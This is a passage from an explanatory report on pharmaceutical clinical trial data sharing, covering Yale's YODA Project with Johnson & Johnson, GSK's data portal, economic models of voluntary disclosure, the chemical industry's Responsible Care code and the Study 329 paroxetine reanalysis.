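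Medtronic had raised similar worries before Johnson & Johnson's agreement existed. Kuntz, Medtronic's chief scientific officer, asked in *Yale-Medtronic Experience*, an October 2012 presentation, whether a person requesting data has an "interest in the truth", whether they are competent to analyse it, and whether they should have to commit to their methods beforehand. The rules Yale later wrote with Johnson & Johnson gave companies much of the reassurance he wanted, without giving them a veto.

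### Does it matter who appoints the reviewers?

Sudlow, Branson and colleagues (2016), in *EFSPI/PSI working group on data sharing*, distinguish three kinds of review panel. A company's own employees know the trials best, but outsiders may suspect them of approving only research that suits the company. Outside experts selected by the company draw less suspicion, though the company still pays them directly. A third party such as Yale can both choose and pay the reviewers, which Sudlow and colleagues call ideal for truly independent decisions.

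Yale mainly offers credibility. GSK could answer the critics who doubted its panel only by approving awkward requests over several years, while Johnson & Johnson could answer such doubts at once because it no longer had the power to refuse requests. Hiding applicants' names also helps keep the company from treating known critics differently, although in a small field the topic alone may reveal who is applying.

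Letting Yale decide also helps the company when a request is refused. If Johnson & Johnson itself rejected a badly designed study of one of its drugs, people would reasonably wonder what it was hiding, but a refusal from Yale would raise much less suspicion.

Letting Yale decide may have made less difference to the number of approvals. Yale had not rejected any request for Johnson & Johnson's data by August 2018, but GSK's panel had not refused anyone in its first months either. Some researchers may never have applied to a company's panel because they expected a refusal, and rejection counts would leave them out.

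The obvious objection is that the companies have paid the entire cost of the YODA Project, and Johnson & Johnson could presumably end the partnership if Yale's decisions became too inconvenient. Krumholz had already faced this criticism over Medtronic's funding. He answered in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Sunshine in medical research* that anyone who distrusted the findings because of the money could check the data themselves. That is a good defence of the Infuse analyses, but a weaker one of decisions about access, because an applicant whom Yale turned away would have no data to check.

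A better safeguard is that Yale publishes its reviews, its decisions and the company's factual checks. So far there is no sign that the funding has made Yale protective of the company. If it had, we would expect at least a few refusals among the first hundred requests. Still, much of this evidence comes from Ross and colleagues, who run the project and wrote their account with employees of Johnson & Johnson and Medtronic. They would like broader funding, such as research grants that pay for the use of shared data, but doubt this would work because grants are already so hard to get.

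### Bristol-Myers Squibb and Duke

Bristol-Myers Squibb made a similar arrangement with Duke University. Duke manages the requests and their review, and gives approved researchers the data through a secure system. As at Johnson & Johnson, the company's staff prepare the data but take no active part in decisions and do not deal with applicants directly, according to Sudlow and colleagues. A researcher who wants to compare drugs from both companies therefore has to apply to both universities.

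Joanne Waldstreicher, Johnson & Johnson's chief medical officer, later said that several other companies had followed its example, but few of them gave a university the final say. Of 14 companies that Applied Clinical Trials lists as sharing data through Yale, Duke or the portal that grew out of GSK's, only Johnson & Johnson, Medtronic and Bristol-Myers Squibb used a university. The portal's companies moved somewhat closer to this arrangement in August 2015, when the Wellcome Trust took over running their independent review.

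Yale attracted few new partners. SI-BONE, a small device company, joined in 2016 to share data on a single implant. By January 2026 the project's only partners were Johnson & Johnson and its spun-off consumer business, Kenvue. If companies had gained much by giving up the veto, or been harmed much by keeping it, more of them would probably have come to Yale.

### How much did researchers use the data?

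The first detailed figures, from August 2018, cover almost four years of access:

| Johnson & Johnson data, August 2018 | Number |
|---|---|
| Trials listed | 270 |
| Requests received | 100 |
| Approved | 90 |
| Withdrawn or closed | 8 |
| Still under review | 2 |
| Rejected | 0 |
| Publications | 12 |

Yale had asked for changes to 36 of the 100 proposals, mostly to clarify them. Researchers had requested 68% of the listed trials, a high share that Ross and colleagues attribute to preparing data only on request. Only 24 requests aimed to check published results. More researchers wanted to study new questions or combine the data with other trials, so the hostile reanalysis that companies had feared was not the main use.

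Of the 82 research teams given access, 19 had given up because they were too busy or could not manage the statistics in the secure workspace. The workspace was hard to learn and sometimes closed without warning, losing people's work. Combining the data with trials from elsewhere was also difficult. Ross, who co-directs the project with Krumholz, recalled in Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025) that many early applicants had treated the data as an "extra" project. Yale responded by reviewing each project annually and insisting more firmly that researchers report their results, and it later replaced the workspace.

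Output then grew, and by 1 January 2025 Yale had approved 431 proposals, which had led to 157 publications. Johnson & Johnson's *Ten years of YODA* (2024) had given 433 proposals and 154 publications two months earlier, so the counts are not exact. The latest figures, from January 2026, are 215 publications from 166 projects, with more than 500 trials available. At least six in ten approved projects had not yet published, though some of them were recent. One published project, a review of the tuberculosis drug bedaquiline, informed the World Health Organization's treatment guidance.

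### Why did the company agree?

Yale's YODA Project requires full authority over the release of data from every company it works with, so Johnson & Johnson had to accept this to work with Yale. The company could have avoided giving Yale that authority by appointing a panel instead, as Roche and Pfizer did. Yale Daily News reports that Johnson & Johnson chose Yale because no other university had a project dedicated to sharing clinical trial data. That explains why it chose Yale over other universities, but not why it wanted a university at all.

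The newspaper also reports that the two sides agreed on 6 January 2014, after 16 months of negotiations. The talks would then have begun in September 2012, a month before GSK's pledge and nine months before the EMA published its draft policy. The 16-month figure comes from a student newspaper and may be rounded, and if it is two months too long, the talks began after GSK's pledge. But if the figure is roughly right, Johnson & Johnson was considering outside control of its data well before the industry had a common position.

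This conflicts with the Future of Privacy Forum's account, which presents the company's search for an independent body as part of its effort to comply with the 2013 principles. The talks were already ten months old when the principles appeared, so the principles cannot have started them. The principles also required much less than the company agreed to. They may have helped conclude the talks, since they took effect the month the company signed. In its announcement, Johnson & Johnson (2014) expressed support for the principles but described its own agreement as "a new standard".

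European regulation is harder to rule out. The EMA's plan to publish trial data became public in July 2012, two months before the talks apparently began, and the agency was already releasing CSRs on request. A company that expected to lose control of its reports in Europe gave up less by sharing them voluntarily. But the EMA did not hold the electronic patient-level datasets, so the prospect of EMA disclosure does little to explain why Johnson & Johnson offered these, or why it let someone else decide who got them.

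Personal conviction seems to have mattered more at Johnson & Johnson than at most companies. Waldstreicher told Alsumidaie, in *J&J Propels Data Clinical Trial Data Sharing*, that she had been arguing for responsible data sharing inside the company while Krumholz was promoting it from outside. They had been classmates at medical school, and realised they wanted the same thing when they met again at an Institute of Medicine conference. She argued that shared data could answer new questions, and that companies owed it to trial volunteers to make full use of their records.

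She gave this account after the programme had become a success, so it may make the decision sound more personal than it was. It also leaves out how she persuaded her colleagues. But unlike the other motives, it does explain why the company chose the strictest form of independence on offer. It is easier to give a veto to someone you have known since medical school than to a stranger, particularly when he has already shown with Medtronic that he will treat a company fairly. Krumholz had called Medtronic a "partner" and praised it for doing something brave, even though the analyses did not favour its product.

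Johnson & Johnson could watch that experiment while negotiating. The two teams sent Yale their draft reports in August 2012, apparently just before the talks began, and published them in June 2013. By the time the company signed, it knew that Medtronic had survived the publicity and that very few outsiders had asked for the data. Ross later said that companies grew more comfortable once they saw that the "sky did not fall".

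Johnson & Johnson also had reason to improve its reputation. In November 2013, two months before it signed with Yale, it agreed to pay $2.2 billion to settle US claims, largely about how it had marketed the antipsychotic Risperdal and other drugs. Speaking about the industry in general, Robert Alpern, the dean of Yale's medical school, said drug companies understood that sharing data could help their public image.

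The settlement came more than a year after the talks began, so it cannot have prompted them. But a case of that size takes years to resolve, so the company's leaders probably knew in 2012 that something like it was coming. The wish to improve the company's image may well have helped Waldstreicher win the argument. However, the case was mainly about marketing, whereas GSK's troubles had centred on hidden results, so opening the trial records addressed Johnson & Johnson's problem less directly than it addressed GSK's.

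The trials Johnson & Johnson shared are some evidence that it wanted more than good publicity. GSK's original offer had let GSK decide whether to release the worst Paxil trials. Johnson & Johnson made its older trials available, and in 2018 Risperdal had 25 trials on Yale's list, more than any other product. One of the first dozen publications examined whether antipsychotics of the same generation as Risperdal raise the short-term risk of death. A company concerned only with its image would hardly have risked such a study, even though the ban on using the data in lawsuits limited what the study could cost the company.

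## When does it pay a company to share before it must?

No law required the drug companies that had offered trial data by January 2014 to do so, and their terms differed widely. Economists have studied voluntary disclosure since the early 1980s, mostly with sellers and investors in mind. Their models help explain what a company could gain by sharing and why its rivals might sensibly choose not to, though we can't infer from them what GSK's directors were thinking.

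### Silence as bad news

The simplest model implies that companies would disclose what they know without a rule. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If he says there are at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers always assume the worst that fits his words, he does best to give the exact number. This holds even for a monopolist, such as a company with a patented drug.

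Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", so he reveals everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, but the buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes the rest are no better than the worst one he heard.

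A doctor reading a ten-page article about a trial with a 1,500-page report is in much the same position as that buyer. But the doctor would have to know how much was missing to discount the article properly. Someone who read only the journals could not have known that 23 of the 74 antidepressant trials in Turner's study were missing from them.

### Why companies keep quiet anyway

Both results depend on the strong assumptions that disclosure costs nothing and that buyers know the seller has something to disclose. Milgrom acknowledges that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

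In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens when disclosure is costly. To illustrate his result with the apples and some invented numbers, suppose every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely and labelling a box costs the seller the value of ten apples. A seller with 12 apples would keep the value of only two after paying for the label, so he stays silent. Buyers know this, so they no longer assume that an unlabelled box is empty. The market settles where sellers with fewer than 20 apples stay silent and buyers pay the value of ten apples for an unlabelled box, because ten is the average among those boxes. A seller with exactly 20 gets the value of ten either way. If labels cost more, more sellers stay silent.

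Much of the harm a drug company risks by sharing data comes from what its rivals might learn. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers also withhold information whose release would not affect their firm's future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has information. Suppose labels are free, but half the sellers have never counted their apples and buyers can't tell which half. A seller who counted only 30 can then stay silent and pass as one who never counted. With these numbers, every seller who counted fewer than about 41 apples stays silent.

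Before trial registers existed, the same uncertainty let drug companies withhold results without drawing suspicion. Few outsiders knew that GSK had run two further failed trials of Paxil in young people, so most could infer nothing from its silence about them. Registers then showed which trials existed. By 2012 outsiders knew that companies held patient-level data from those trials, so they could tell when a company was choosing not to share it.

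Disclosure still had a cost, but controlled access reduced it by keeping the data from rivals. Verrecchia's result therefore helps explain why companies preferred controlled access to publishing their clinical study reports (CSRs).

Grossman's argument also suggests that companies gain most from openness when the truth is better than what people already assume. After its guilty plea, GSK had good reason to think that people assumed the worst.

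### What companies did when their rivals disclosed

*Do firms respond to peer disclosures* (Capkun, Lou and colleagues, 2023) found that the more results a company's peers had disclosed from closely related trials, the less likely the company was to disclose its own. This is the opposite of what we would expect if withholding results looked worse once competitors had disclosed theirs.

*Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation*, by Capkun and Wang, uses 4,794 observations from ClinicalTrials.gov between 2008 and 2014. The sample includes only firms that reported results promptly for some trials but not others, and whose finances Capkun and Wang could examine. The US government fined no company for missing its one-year deadline for results during the rule's first seven years. Companies could therefore treat the deadline as optional, which makes the data a reasonable test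 of voluntary behaviour.

Capkun and Wang explain the finding this way: when peers have reported on a condition, investors understand the field better and learn less from another set of results, but the company still reveals as much to its competitors. The details mostly fit this account. The effect was stronger where more trials competed, and weaker where the company was further along in its research than its peers. It was also weaker when the peers' results were bad news for the company, as measured by its share price. Such a company has more reason to show that its own drug is different, which is closer to what Grossman would predict. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the researchers extended the period they studied to as much as five years after a trial ended.

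*Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) also found that drug companies in more competitive markets were less likely to disclose trial results. A legal duty changed companies' behaviour more reliably than their rivals' example did. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, found that when the United States tightened its disclosure rule in 2017, companies disclosed more results, and sooner, but their trials took longer to complete.

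All this evidence is about summary results, which any competitor can read. Controlled access to patient-level data reveals less to competitors, so companies may be less deterred from offering it. Still, the findings are a reason to doubt that GSK's example was enough to make the other companies share their data.

### Heading off a rule

A company may also share data because it fears a rule. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled companies that restrain themselves to deter people from campaigning for regulation. Organising and lobbying for a rule is expensive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rule would be worth 50 to consumers and that campaigning for it would cost them 30. If companies voluntarily provide benefits worth 25, the rule would add only another 25, which is less than the campaign would cost. The companies can then avoid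 the rule by providing half the benefit it would have required.

Maxwell and colleagues supported the model with data on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies responded to the threat by cutting their releases.

The model fits the European dispute only partly. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) was already releasing companies' clinical study reports (CSRs) on request, so companies could do little to pre-empt disclosure by sharing them voluntarily. Pre-emption was more likely to work for electronic patient-level datasets, which the EMA did not yet hold and which most companies offered more freely than CSRs.

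### An invented example with ten companies

Another problem with sharing early to prevent a rule is that every company benefits if it works, including those that did nothing to help.

Ten companies face a rule that would cost each of them 100, and the probability that it comes is 0.6. Each company can join a voluntary scheme that costs it 20. If the rule comes anyway, it replaces the scheme, so a volunteer pays 100 rather than 120. Each volunteer reduces the probability of the rule by 0.04.

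| Number of volunteers | Probability of the rule | Expected cost to each volunteer | Expected cost to each company that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | – | 60 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 64.8 | 56 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 58.4 | 48 |
| 9 | 0.24 | 39.2 | 24 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 36 | – |

If nobody volunteers, each company expects to lose 0.6 × 100 = 60. If they all do, each expects to lose 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36. Every company would prefer that, but none wants to start, because a lone volunteer expects to lose 0.56 × 100 + 0.44 × 20 = 64.8. Volunteering alone is worthwhile only if it brings the company a private gain of more than 4.8. It also saves the other nine companies 4 each, but they pay the volunteer nothing.

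Volunteering doesn't become more attractive as others join. When nine companies have volunteered, the tenth expects to lose 36 if it joins and 24 if it doesn't. The first company to volunteer therefore needs its own reason to do so, and the rest need a joint commitment that is hard to get out of. The commitment doesn't have to include every company, since three that commit together do slightly better than if nobody had volunteered. But any one of the three would do better still by dropping out if the other two stayed in.

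A company could make up the missing 4.8 in several ways. Innes and Sam (2008) list motives for voluntary pollution cuts that would also apply to sharing data, including avoiding future liability, deterring boycotts, attracting fewer inspections and encouraging rules that cost rivals more. A large company might also have more influence than the others. If its move alone cut the probability of the rule by 0.1, it would break even with no private gain. It would also break even if going first let it shape the eventual rule so that complying cost about 91 instead of 100.

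Events in 2012 and 2013 fit this fairly well. GSK moved alone and had private reasons to, chiefly its reputation. Most other companies committed together, in the 2013 principles, after the EMA had announced a timetable. But the principles were not hard to shirk, because each company certified its own compliance.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

The American chemical industry made a joint commitment of this kind in October 1989, when its trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join. Thousands of people had died after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries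 that the public and government see as dangerous, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices among them. The codes required members to keep reducing their waste but set no numerical targets. Members assessed their own progress each year, and nobody checked the assessments. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

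In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions reports that factories must file with the US government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

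Large and well-known companies and those that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to be members. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. Members also polluted more than other companies in the same branch of the industry, which makes sense because a company with a poor record has more use for a respectable label.

Members did not clean up faster than non-members. In some of the analyses they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Few companies joined or left during the period, so this stricter test had little data to draw on. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. There is therefore good evidence that the programme brought no visible improvement among its members, but weaker evidence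 that it made them worse. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period.

In the invented example, a company that signs up but takes no action fares better than one that openly abstains. If nine others volunteer in earnest and everyone believes the tenth has too, the tenth expects to lose 20, compared with 24 if it abstains. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses this problem alongside free-riding and notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails.

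King and Lenox suggest that such programmes need penalties imposed by informed outsiders. They contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's safety institute, which could pass its findings to a government regulator with the power to shut a plant. By 2002 the chemical industry could reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a government report according to which his research with Lenox helped improve Responsible Care.

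Like the early Responsible Care, the 2013 principles called for procedures and left companies to vouch for themselves. Their one advantage was that researchers who apply for data find out whether they get it and can complain if they don't, whereas a chemical company's neighbours can't easily measure its emissions.

### What the models leave out

Unlike the ten identical companies in the example, real companies face different costs from sharing. The cost depends on what the records contain, which a company may not know until someone reanalyses them. For most medicines it would be some staff time and a secure website. For a few, as with Avandia, it could include lost sales and lawsuits from patients. An average of 20 can therefore include a small chance of a very large loss, which a cautious legal department would weigh heavily. Fear of litigation can also favour sharing, since GSK's experience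 with Paxil had shown that hiding results can lead to a lawsuit too.

Conviction is harder to include in the model, because a strong enough conviction can justify any cost and so explain any decision. Andrew Witty at GSK and Joanne Waldstreicher at Johnson & Johnson both said they believed in openness, and we could enter that belief in the example as a private gain of more than 4.8, but it is more useful to compare what their companies did with what a company without that belief would have done. A company that only wanted to make a rule less likely could have signed the 2013 principles and kept control of its data. Johnson & Johnson also gave up its veto, and wanting to make a rule less likely does little to explain that.

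## What did sharing cost the companies, and did they keep their promises?

When drug companies promised to share patient-level data, they feared that hostile researchers would reanalyse their trials, lawyers would use the data in court, rivals would learn their secrets, someone would identify patients, and they would get too many requests. Very little of this happened, mainly because few researchers applied for the data and hardly any of them wanted to check a company's published results. The largest companies mostly kept their promises, but these didn't cover many of the trials behind the newest medicines.

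### How few people asked

GSK's portal grew into ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, the largest of the platforms. Brian Strom, the chair of GSK's original panel, told Tolvin (2014), in *Data sharing in pharmaceutical industry shows progress*, that ten companies had listed more than 1,200 trials there by October 2014. A year later, 13 companies had listed 3,049 trials.

The panel's four members described their work in *Data Sharing — Is the Juice Worth the Squeeze?* (Strom, Buyse and colleagues, 2016). Between May 2013 and November 2015 they received 177 proposals and approved 144. Applicants withdrew the other 33 when the panel asked for more detail, and most submitted new proposals covering more trials.

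A team at Duke University, which runs Bristol-Myers Squibb's programme, found that researchers had requested only 505 of the 3,255 trials (16%) available on three platforms by the end of 2015, according to Clinical Research News' *Researchers Find Uses for Open Access Trial Databases* (2016). Researchers had requested 68% of Johnson & Johnson's listed trials through Yale by 2018, but that programme had fewer trials and had been running for longer.

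Demand did not grow as the portal became better known. *Ethics approval in applications for open-access clinical trial data* (So and Knoppers, 2017) used records supplied by the portal, which show that it received 172 proposals from June 2014 to February 2017. That is about one every six days, slightly slower than the rate in the panel's figures. Since the launch, 91 approved requests were for GSK's data and none were for Daiichi Sankyo's.

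Researchers have applied for other datasets in larger numbers. The US National Cancer Institute opened the data from two cancer screening trials in November 2012 and received 455 requests in four years, according to *Data sharing in clinical trials*. Two Alzheimer's studies released the data they had collected before randomisation, and *Maximizing the Utility of Alzheimer's Disease Trial Data* counts 1,506 requests between December 2018 and May 2024. Comparing a few large research datasets with thousands of ordinary drug trials isn't entirely fair, but the gap is big enough to suggest that something about the companies' portal put researchers off.

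The application process was one likely deterrent. Geifman, Bollyky and colleagues submitted four proposals and, in *Opening clinical trial data* (2015), described the process as slow and "demotivating". They had to write a detailed plan, wait for the panel, then wait again while every company involved signed an agreement and prepared its data. Strom and his colleagues replied that part of the delay occurred because these applicants had left out some of the supporting information.

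The secure workspace also deterred researchers. They could analyse the data only inside it, so they struggled to combine a company's trials with data from elsewhere. The Alzheimer's researchers, by contrast, let approved applicants download the files. Strom's panel, which ran the access system, concluded that "true data sharing" would be better than access through a dedicated website. But only 24 of the lead investigators answered the panel's survey, so we don't know how common these complaints were. Eric Peterson, who directed Duke's clinical research institute, had a simpler explanation. He told Applied Clinical Trials that the platforms had failed "to get the word out".

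### What happened to each fear

Hostile reanalysis was rare. Only three of the 177 proposals to Strom's panel aimed to confirm a trial's original results. The Duke team, whose count overlaps with the panel's, found five such projects among 234 proposals, and only one of the five had led to a publication. Most applicants wanted to use the data for something new, such as predicting which patients would respond to a treatment. Strom and his colleagues concluded that the companies' fears had not come true. They were right that attacks were few, but a single competent critic is enough to threaten a company that is hiding something damaging.

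Strom also told Rutgers, his university, that fears about the data being used in lawsuits had not come true. The panel could not easily judge this, because an applicant who hoped to help a plaintiff would have been unlikely to say so in the proposal. But a lawsuit that relied on the shared data would have been public, and the companies would have had good reason to complain about it.

There is slightly better evidence on whether sharing helped rivals. To attract more companies, the portal had let a few of them veto requests for commercial reasons. By the end of 2015, none of these companies had been worried enough by a request to veto it, although the approved applicants included researchers who worked for companies. A rival might still learn something useful from a published reanalysis.

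The risk that patients could be identified mainly affected which data researchers could get. All 13 companies on the portal excluded data that would be hard to anonymise, such as data from trials in rare diseases or at a single hospital. They also turned down many requests for unlisted trials for this reason. Neither the panel nor So and Knoppers mention a case in which someone identified a patient. The precautions may have helped prevent this, but they also meant that the shared data produced less research for patients with rare diseases.

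The companies' main expenses, according to So and Knoppers, were experts to assess requests, lawyers to draft contracts, staff to monitor researchers, and technicians to build and run the databases. GSK spent "millions of dollars" launching its system and making 1,500 trials available, according to Rutgers. If the total was $10 million, to take an illustrative figure, GSK would have spent less than $7,000 per trial, and the total would be about 0.3% of the $3 billion it had paid in its 2012 settlement with the US government.

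Low demand also helped keep the cost down. Companies on the portal prepared a trial's data only after the panel had approved a request and everyone had signed the agreement, so they never had to prepare the data from most of the trials they listed.

### The reanalysis of Study 329

The most hostile request concerned Study 329, the trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents that had led to New York's lawsuit against GSK in 2004. In 2013 Peter Doshi and other researchers started an initiative to get unreported trials published and misreported ones corrected. They asked companies to do this themselves. If a company didn't, outsiders would, using whatever documents they could get.

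The group wrote to GSK on 14 June 2013, but GSK did not offer to correct any of its trials. It later defended the 2001 article on Study 329, which had called the drug safe and effective, saying the article accurately reflected its authors' "honestly-held views". A team of seven researchers then decided to reanalyse the trial themselves. They sent GSK their plan on 28 October 2013, GSK approved it on 4 December, and they published the result as *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015).

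GSK could easily have refused the request. Study 329 was too old to be covered by its pledge, and two members of the team had worked on lawsuits against the company. David Healy was an expert witness for plaintiffs in cases about paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyse GSK's documents for a class action over this trial. When GSK made its pledge in 2012, Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ* had said that requests like this one would be the real test, and GSK passed it by granting the request.

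GSK did not make the work easy, though. It had already posted the clinical study report (CSR) on its website, along with appendices listing each patient's side effects, and the team got the trial's electronic data through GSK's secure portal. But the team also wanted the case report forms, on which doctors had originally recorded what happened to each patient. After long negotiations, GSK supplied the forms for all 275 patients, about 77,000 pages.

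The researchers could view these forms only through a remote desktop, which they nicknamed the "periscope". It showed one page at a time, and they could not print pages or write notes on them. Jureidini and Nardo (2014), in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data*, complained that they also had to enter several passwords repeatedly. The team needed about 1,000 hours to check the forms of 93 patients, a third of the total, and chose patients who had dropped out or become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing from these forms, with no obvious pattern.

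The trial had compared paroxetine with placebo and with imipramine, an older antidepressant, for eight weeks. On average, depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. The differences were not statistically significant, and all were below the four points that the trial's protocol had set as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. Neither drug beat placebo on any measure the protocol had specified. The company's clinical study report contained the same figures, and an FDA reviewer had called the study "a failed trial" in 2002, according to *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015). On whether the drug worked, the reanalysis mainly published in a medical journal what regulators already knew.

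The findings on harm were more striking. This table shows how many patients had suicidal or self-injurious behaviour according to each source:

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's CSR | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The reanalysts counted about 12% of the patients on paroxetine as affected, compared with 2% on placebo. They went back to the doctors' own words rather than relying on the company's label of "emotional lability", and coded them again with a standard medical dictionary, without knowing which treatment each patient had received. They also included events while patients were coming off the drug.

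These numbers are small, and they depend on judgement. Le Noury and her colleagues acknowledge that someone else could classify a few cases differently, and they ran no statistical tests on the harms because they knew of no valid way to interpret such tests. They also published their data and their reasoning for each case, which is the best answer to the suspicion that researchers with ties to plaintiffs would find what they wanted.

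The team took its count of suicidal patients from the CSR, which anyone could download. The case report forms included side effects that the company had not copied into the CSR's listings. For the 31 paroxetine patients whose forms the team checked, the forms recorded 159 side effects and the listings recorded 136. But critics could have made the most damaging comparison without GSK's portal. This supports the AllTrials campaign's decision to prioritize publishing CSRs over sharing patient-level data.

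GSK suffered little visible harm. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Analysis of paroxetine trial sparks debate over access to trial data*, its spokesperson said the drug's label had carried clear warnings for more than a decade, so the company didn't believe the reanalysis "affects patient safety". According to Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?*, doctors were unlikely to change what they prescribed. GSK also presented its help to the reanalysis team as proof of its commitment to transparency.

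The journal that published the 2001 article came under more lasting pressure. On 8 September 2025 George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families of children who died by suicide after taking Paxil, sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, but not GSK, to force a retraction. Three weeks later the journal attached the first formal warning to the article, 24 years after publishing it, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026 because Murgatroyd had not shown that the article counted as a consumer product. The journal had not finished its review by then, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

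However, Study 329 is an imperfect test of how much a hostile reanalysis can harm a company, because GSK had already settled with New York, pleaded guilty and paid its fines before anyone outside saw the data. A reanalysis that revealed an unknown danger in a profitable drug could do far more harm.

### Which trials could researchers actually request?

GSK carried out the main parts of its plan. It added its global trials going back to December 2000, as promised, and an outside body, the Wellcome Trust, took over the review panel.

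Isabelle Boutron of Paris Descartes University and her colleagues checked how complete the portal was for four companies that had each listed at least 100 trials, using US registry entries for the same drugs. The companies had listed 512 of 966 registered trials (53%), according to Medical Xpress' *Lack of voluntary data sharing from industry-funded clinical trials* (2016). The share ranged from 33% for Roche to 66% for GSK. The listed trials included 74% of the participants, so the missing ones were smaller on average. These companies were among the most active on the portal, so the industry average was probably lower.

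Hopkins, Rowland and Sorich (2018), in *Data sharing from pharmaceutical industry sponsored clinical studies*, examined 61 company-sponsored trials published in leading medical journals in the second half of 2015. Two years later, they looked up each company's policy and, where necessary, asked whether researchers could request the data.

| Result of the enquiry | Trials |
|---|---|
| Data available on request | 9 |
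| Company does not share patient-level data | 15 |
| Trial still following patients | 5 |
| Medicine not approved in both the US and the EU, or still under review | 5 |
| Company no longer developing the medicine | 1 |
| No answer within three months | 22 |
| Company would answer only after receiving a full research proposal | 4 |

Only 15% of the trials were therefore clearly available. Two more companies said yes after the three-month deadline, and counting them would raise the figure to 18%. Hopkins and his colleagues note that an earlier audit of large heart drug trials had also found 15% available. The two samples are quite different, so the matching figures are only weak evidence that availability had not improved.

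All nine available trials came from members of PhRMA or EFPIA, the trade associations that had issued the 2013 principles. Members accounted for 30 of the 61 trials, so researchers could definitely request 30% of members' trials and none of the others. Nearly all member companies also had a public sharing policy, compared with 5% of non-members. The principles may have caused some of this difference, but members also tend to be larger, and large companies can more easily afford to share.

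A company could refuse many of these requests without breaking its promises. The 2013 principles covered only medicines approved in both the United States and the European Union, and they set no deadline for sharing. Many companies' own policies also excluded trials in which patients were still being followed. A company can publish a cancer trial's main result and win approval while it continues to track how long the patients live. Two years after publication, 62% of the cancer trials in the sample had not finished. Doctors could therefore prescribe a drug for years before anyone outside the company could request the data behind its approval.

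These exclusions still mattered a decade after the associations published their principles. *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing* (Modi, Kichenadasse and colleagues, 2023) cites research on 115 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved over the previous ten years. More than half of the trials supporting those approvals were ineligible for sharing. For nivolumab, pembrolizumab and pomalidomide, three of the ten best-selling cancer drugs, 90% of the trials summarised on the label were ineligible. Much of the patient-level data behind the approved COVID-19 vaccines was also unavailable.

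The review panels refused very few requests, although the argument over controlled access in 2013 had been mostly about who would sit on them. By early 2017, reviewers at ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com had turned down only 14 applications for not meeting the requirements, mostly because the applicants weren't asking for patient-level data. The companies exercised their power mainly by deciding which trials were eligible before any panel saw a request. Modi and colleagues want companies to publish lists of ineligible trials, with the reasons and the date when each will become available. Publishing these lists would take little effort and would make convenient excuses easier to spot.

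Researchers who requested data outside the shared portals had less protection. The 2015 *BMJ* analysis *Are manufacturers sharing data as promised?* describes a request to AstraZeneca that lasted nine months. The applicants answered all the company's questions and sent it their protocol and grant application, but AstraZeneca refused the request. The company announced its own review board that year and offered data only from recent trials.

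Academic researchers often didn't share their data either. Hopkins and colleagues cite an attempt to get the data from 37 trials published in the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, two journals with strong sharing policies. Researchers supplied complete data for only 17, although most of the 37 had no industry funding. Modi and colleagues credit members of the two trade associations with doing more than universities, and more than the law required. The audits show limits in what companies promised more than failures to keep those promises.

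### What did the companies gain?

Papers from the shared data were slow to appear. By the end of 2015, the companies on ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com knew of one published paper and four more submitted to journals. That was a poor result for 144 approved projects, but it was also very early. Johnson & Johnson's data at Yale also produced few papers in its first four years and many more later. Recruiting and following patients is the most expensive part of a trial, so even a modest number of good papers from existing data can be worth the cost.

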